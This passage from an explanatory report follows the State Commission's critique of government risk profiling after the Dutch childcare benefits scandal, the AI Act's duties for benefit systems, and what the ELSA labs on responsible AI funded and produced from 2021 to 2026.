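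The commission argues that profiling is a political choice which agencies present as a technical one. It says the state decides to treat citizens differently without concrete suspicion against them, usually without public debate, and that those most affected have little influence. Like Amnesty, the commission warns of feedback loops. It adds that someone who fits the profiles of several agencies may face repeated checks. Research by Eindhoven University of Technology for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which the commission cites, concluded that quantitative fairness methods alone cannot establish or remedy discrimination.

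Its argument about effectiveness is less conclusive. The commission says that agencies often fail to show that profiling works better than random checks, and that profiling might weaken compliance if people outside the targeted groups come to expect fewer checks. The lack of evidence is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the agencies, but it does not show that profiling fails.

The commission would replace profiling with random checks or with checks on everyone. Random checks treat people equally and are easy to explain, but they may catch little when an agency has few inspectors. If the Benefits Office had drawn its 100 monthly reviews at random from some 583,000 households, each household could have expected a review about once every 486 years. Checking everyone would have required far more staff or made people wait longer for advances. A modest random sample would still have shown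 how common mistakes were and whether the model found them better than chance. If the government insists on profiling, the commission wants it to first show that the profile is necessary, proportionate and free of discriminatory effects.

The commission also found a gap in legal protection. People generally cannot complain to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about discrimination by the government when it acts as a public authority. Racial discrimination in social security is an exception, so the institute could handle dozens of complaints about the benefits scandal. In other fields people have to go to the administrative courts, where the cost deters many.

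On this last point, Heerma wrote in July 2026 that work had begun on extending the equal treatment law to government action, and that he expected to have a draft ready for public consultation in the first half of 2027. He did not accept or reject the halt. He said his reply to the profiling report would be part of the cabinet's response to the commission's final report of 8 June, but he could not say what form that response would take or when it would come. Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026) reported that on 8 June he urged public bodies to sign up for a test that helps them find risks of discrimination in their own work.

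Some members of parliament wanted a quicker answer. On 10 June, Beckerman (2026) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* to carry out the profiling recommendations. Heerma's next progress letter, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), still dealt with planning the cabinet's response.

### What the AI Act requires of benefit systems

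The European AI Act turns some of the earlier advice into legal duties. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system and make human oversight possible. A public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, register the use and inform the people concerned.

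The benefits model would probably have fallen under these rules, since it learned from examples and estimated whether an application was incorrect. An agency could object that choosing files for manual review is not assessing eligibility. Such disputes matter because agencies classify their own systems. According to the State Commission, the AP warned in early 2026 that public bodies were misclassifying algorithms to avoid the Act's transparency rules. The Act contains no general ban on using nationality as an indicator, so it does not meet Amnesty's demand.

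The EU AI Act's ban on certain forms of social scoring has applied since February 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*, which covers the AP's consultation on the ban, cites the 2024 inquiry's report to illustrate how risk profiling can discriminate.

The timetable for the duties on high-risk systems is less settled. In March 2026 the Staten-Generaal (2026), the Dutch parliament, noted that most of the Act's obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By then the European Commission had proposed a delay, under which the duties for the category that includes benefit systems would start on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The AP wrote in February that the timing depended on European negotiations, but urged organisations to speed up their preparations. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems that public authorities already use need not comply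 until August 2030 unless their design changes significantly.

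## What the ELSA labs took up, 2021 to 2026

The first ELSA labs got their money from a call for research on human-centred AI that the Dutch Research Council (NWO) and the Netherlands AI Coalition launched in 2021, not from AiNed. Start-up money that the Ministry of Economic Affairs had given the coalition paid for part of the call. In January 2022 five labs received more than €10.9 million in total, according to CWI's *More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs* (2022), or about €2.1 million each, according to Leiden University (2022). The two funding streams are easy to confuse because the Growth Fund had allotted AiNed's labs a similar sum in 2021 and NWO later ran AiNed's call as well, but the labs closest to the scandal's issues had no AiNed money.

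### Who paid for which lab

The five labs study defence, public safety, media and democracy, sustainable food, and healthcare in the northern Netherlands. This selection partly reflects which ministries initiated the call. The Netherlands AI Coalition lists five, including Defence, Justice and Security, and Education, Culture and Science, and three of the four funding categories match those ministries' fields. Neither the Ministry of Finance, which is responsible for the Benefits Office, nor the Ministry of Social Affairs was an initiator. A partnership on benefits could have applied under "other societal challenges", where the food and healthcare labs won their grants, but no ministry had reserved a category for benefits.

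The Ministry of the Interior directly funded a sixth lab, on poverty and debt, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition's *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of AI* (2023), a magazine about the labs. The ministry also commissioned the IAMA, the human rights assessment for algorithms.

AiNed announced its own call a year after the first awards. Holland High Tech's *Announcement of NGF Call for Proposals* (2023) gave a budget of about €8 million for four projects, at least half of which had to address questions from companies developing AI for the market. The earlier call had addressed questions from public bodies. When AiNed invited proposals in 2024, Computable reported that the budget was €6.8 million and that every project needed a clear economic impact. Projects also had to be in health and care, mobility and logistics, technical industry, or energy and sustainability, so a lab on benefits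 or fraud control would not have qualified.

NWO funded four projects in 2025. Radboud University's *NWO grants for research into ethical AI in healthcare* describes two of them. One, with €1.7 million, studies the conditions that decision support systems must meet before doctors can rely on them. The other, AI for Health Equity, received €2.3 million to study medical AI that works less well for some groups because developers trained it on limited data. It focuses on groups underrepresented in healthcare, according to the University of Amsterdam's *NWO grant for UvA ELSA Lab AI for Health Equity* (2025). The University of Groningen's *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers* (2025) reports that a third project, on technical industry, has €2.4 million for five years.

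Those three grants add up to €6.4 million, which would leave only €400,000 of the reported budget for the fourth project. Either the budget grew or some of the published sums include money from partners. The fourth project also had to fall within one of the call's fields. AiNed has since awarded €3.7 million to a lab on energy and sustainability, according to the University of Twente's *AI4ES project awarded National Growth Fund Grant to advance responsible AI*.

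The Health Equity lab comes closest to the scandal because it studies systems that treat groups unequally. But it looks for harm that arises when a group is missing from the data, whereas the benefits model had an explicit indicator for nationality. The technical industry lab has much less to do with the scandal. Groningen says the lab addresses the slow adoption of AI in manufacturing, caused by complex ethical, legal and societal considerations. In that description, ethical questions are an obstacle that the lab helps to remove, which is close to what critics of such research meant by a "handmaiden".

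### Poverty and Debt

The Poverty and Debt lab in Heerlen has the most direct institutional connection to the scandal. The Netherlands AI Coalition's page about the lab lists the Tax Administration among its initiators, along with DUO, the student-finance agency that later apologised for indirect discrimination in its fraud checks. The page does not mention the Benefits Office separately. There is no documented evidence that the Tax Administration joined to make amends for the scandal, and it had other reasons to join, since it also collects taxes from people who cannot pay them.

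In its 2023 self-description, the lab says that people in poverty could gain a lot from AI but are disproportionately at risk from biased systems, and that they often have to deal with many complex organisations and procedures. This would fit many of the parents, but also poor people in most countries with a welfare state.

One of the lab's projects, Explainable Decisions, uses legal analysis and large language models to link government decisions to the laws and regulations behind them and explain the link in plain language. Parents in the benefits scandal often could not find out which document was missing, and a tool like this might have told them. It would not have helped them with the law itself, because as long as the courts upheld the all-or-nothing reading, the correct explanation would have been that one missing signature meant repaying everything. The lab's page also lists proposals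 for changing legislation among its intended results, and these could do more than any explanation.

The Citizen Engagement project tries to learn from people who rarely take part in research. Steffi Kohl, a researcher at the lab, uses "cultural probes", creative assignments in which participants record their habits, routines and values. In the Netherlands AI Coalition's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (2024), she says she hopes the method avoids some of the stigma that comes with ordinary interviews about poverty. Citizens and community organisations help to design the probes and interpret the results.

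A third project, Data Sharing for Prevention, tests algorithms that predict problem debts. It is the part of the lab's work that most resembles the benefits model.

| | Debt prediction | Benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Notice early that someone is heading for problem debts | Catch incorrect applications early and spare parents large repayments |
| Data | Data shared between organisations, using techniques that protect privacy | Several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was Dutch |
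| Consequence for the person | Early support, if the prediction is used as intended | A manual check, during which the office could hold back the advance |
| Means of challenge | The lab's descriptions set out no procedure | Parents could contest a later decision but could not learn why the model had selected them |

The lab's algorithm and the model have uncomfortably similar purposes, so good intentions do not distinguish them, but their consequences might. If a municipality wrongly predicts that a family is in trouble and offers it a talk with a debt adviser, the family loses an hour. If the same prediction reaches a lender or a fraud team, the family can be refused a loan or investigated. The lab's descriptions mention no such use, but its initiators included the police and the Tax Administration, so it matters who receives the prediction.

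The lab's privacy techniques reduce the exposure of personal files, which was one of the objections to the SyRI fraud-detection system. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their records. Federated learning trains a model on data that stay where they are. But the result is still about a person, and neither technique makes it fair or correct.

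Past debts are also poor training data, because the Tax Administration created many of the parents' debts itself through wrongful recoveries. An algorithm trained on records from those years could learn that low-income parents with childcare benefit are likely to get into debt. That prediction might be accurate, but the right response would have been to change the Tax Administration's behaviour.

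Other parts of the lab's programme have a similar limitation. Citizen Empowerment develops digital prompts that encourage people to change their behaviour before they get into debt. These may help someone who has lost track of their bills, but they would not have helped a parent who had to repay a year's benefit because of a missing signature. Experience Poverty Yourself at least addresses the people who make the rules, using virtual reality to give policymakers a sense of living in poverty.

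By late 2024 the lab still described most of its outcomes as expectations and was working on a governance structure for its method. One of its lessons was that "addressing questions too early can hinder innovation". This is hard to reconcile with its promise to put ethical, legal and societal aspects first from the initial idea. Asking early why the benefits model needed nationality would have taken very little effort.

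### Three labs with a label

Three other proposed labs deal with issues that the scandal raised about government, but they appear to have received only the coalition's label. The coalition gives this label to activities that fit its goals or are of good quality. The label comes with no grant, and the Netherlands AI Coalition had no role in distributing NWO's money. None of the three is among the six funded labs in the 2023 magazine, and AiNed's later call did not cover public administration. The labs' partners may have paid for some of the work themselves. NWO did not necessarily reject them, since they may never have applied for a grant.

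The Public Policy lab comes closest to naming a Dutch scandal as its reason for existing. Its page on the Netherlands AI Coalition's website cites the court's ban on SyRI and warns that irresponsible use of AI in policy can undermine confidence in the government. The lab wants to develop methods for using AI in policymaking. It builds on experiments that the research organisation TNO had run since 2017 on subjects such as youth policy and gas-free neighbourhoods. SyRI is an understandable example, because a court had ruled on the technology itself. But the lab's founders were willing to name a government failure, so tact is a less likely explanation for why they left out the benefits scandal.

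The lab Meaningful Human Control over Public AI Systems would have been the best match for the benefits model. According to its page on the Netherlands AI Coalition's website, it studies algorithms that support decisions in policy implementation, including self-learning ones, and accepts that the conclusion may be not to use AI at all. Such a lab could have shown how little control the Benefits Office's reviewers had when they did not know why the model had selected an application.

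Contestable Urban AI takes up contestability by design, the central idea of the 2021 position paper, but applies it to digital twins, which are computer models of a city. The Netherlands AI Coalition describes a method for building and rebuilding these models in consultation with users and others concerned. Delft University of Technology did produce research on contesting fraud models. Alfrink's thesis there, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), used fraud risk models in Amsterdam as one of its cases. It found that citizens and experts see the transparency of AI differently, so publishing a scorecard might satisfy an expert without helping a parent understand. Delft researchers are also partners in the Contestable Urban AI lab, but it is not evident that the thesis came out of the lab.

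### Where the scandal is missing

No lab names the benefits scandal in the coalition's descriptions of the labs discussed here or in either magazine. The closest to an exception is the remark about the affair that Pascal Wiggers, of the AI, Media & Democracy lab, made to a journalist. Individual researchers may well cite the scandal in their papers, but that would be weak evidence of why anyone set up or funded a lab.

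The scandal's absence is most striking in the Netherlands AI Coalition's *Mensgerichte Artificiële Intelligentie*, the renewed manifesto on human-centred AI, published in August 2023, more than two years after the cabinet resigned. The manifesto warns that prejudice in the use of data can exclude people on a large scale, calls for systems to be monitored after their introduction, and criticises the lack of citizens' voices in the debate. It also discusses how AI affects government decisions. The scandal would have fitted naturally into any of these discussions. The manifesto's review of developments since 2019 instead covers European legislation, new ethical frameworks and generative AI, and the text also discusses Plato's worries about writing and the Ottoman Empire's late start with printing.

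Several labs share themes with the scandal. Poverty and Debt shares the most, followed by Public Policy and Meaningful Human Control. Contestable Urban AI and Health Equity each take up one of its issues, and the healthcare lab in the north pays special attention to people of low socioeconomic status. The public safety lab, AI-MAPS, studies police use of AI and works in neighbourhoods where residents have little trust in the authorities, the subject of *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, 2026). But bias, explanation and participation are standard subjects of European AI ethics, and a Dutch programme would probably have included them without the scandal. The labs on food, defence, technical industry and energy have no visible link to the scandal beyond these general concerns.

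### Results so far

The labs have mostly produced methods, publications and workshops. For AI-MAPS, Majsa Storbeck and colleagues observed climate protests in The Hague from both sides and held about 45 interviews, mainly with activists and police officers. The northern healthcare lab is building an online tool to guide developers and users through ethical and legal questions, with advice from a panel of patients and members of the public. The defence lab is testing reusable designs for cooperation between soldiers and machines. In 2023 it set itself an unusually clear test. It would count as a success if its solutions worked and its advisory board, which includes the Ministry of Defence, accepted them into practice.

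The BBC is the clearest case of an organisation receiving advice about its own use of AI. Hannes Cools and Anna Schjøtt Hansen, of the media lab, studied how the broadcaster handles transparency and decisions about AI. They observed and interviewed staff, ran three workshops and presented two internal reports in April 2024. According to the 2024 magazine, the reports will support future practice at the BBC, but it does not mention any system that the broadcaster changed.

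Mirjam Plantinga, who leads the project that connects the labs, writes in the same magazine that the Netherlands ranks first in the Global Index on Responsible AI, partly because the labs exist. A ranking based partly on the labs' existence does not measure what they achieved. The labs' researchers were more critical when 28 of them compared experiences at a conference in June 2024. They complained that they did not always get enough technical detail to analyse a system, and warned that unequal power between partners could lead to "ethics washing", using ethical language to make a project look better than it is. A lab at the Benefits Office would have faced both problems, and could have done little without access to the scorecard.

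It is too early to reach a final judgement on the labs, because the five NWO projects run for five or six years and AiNed's grants started later. But neither magazine reports that a Dutch public body changed or stopped a system because of a lab. DUO's record suggests that taking part in a lab did not guarantee that an agency would examine its own practices. DUO helped start the Poverty and Debt lab, which had public funding from 2021, but kept using its own discriminatory algorithm until June 2023.
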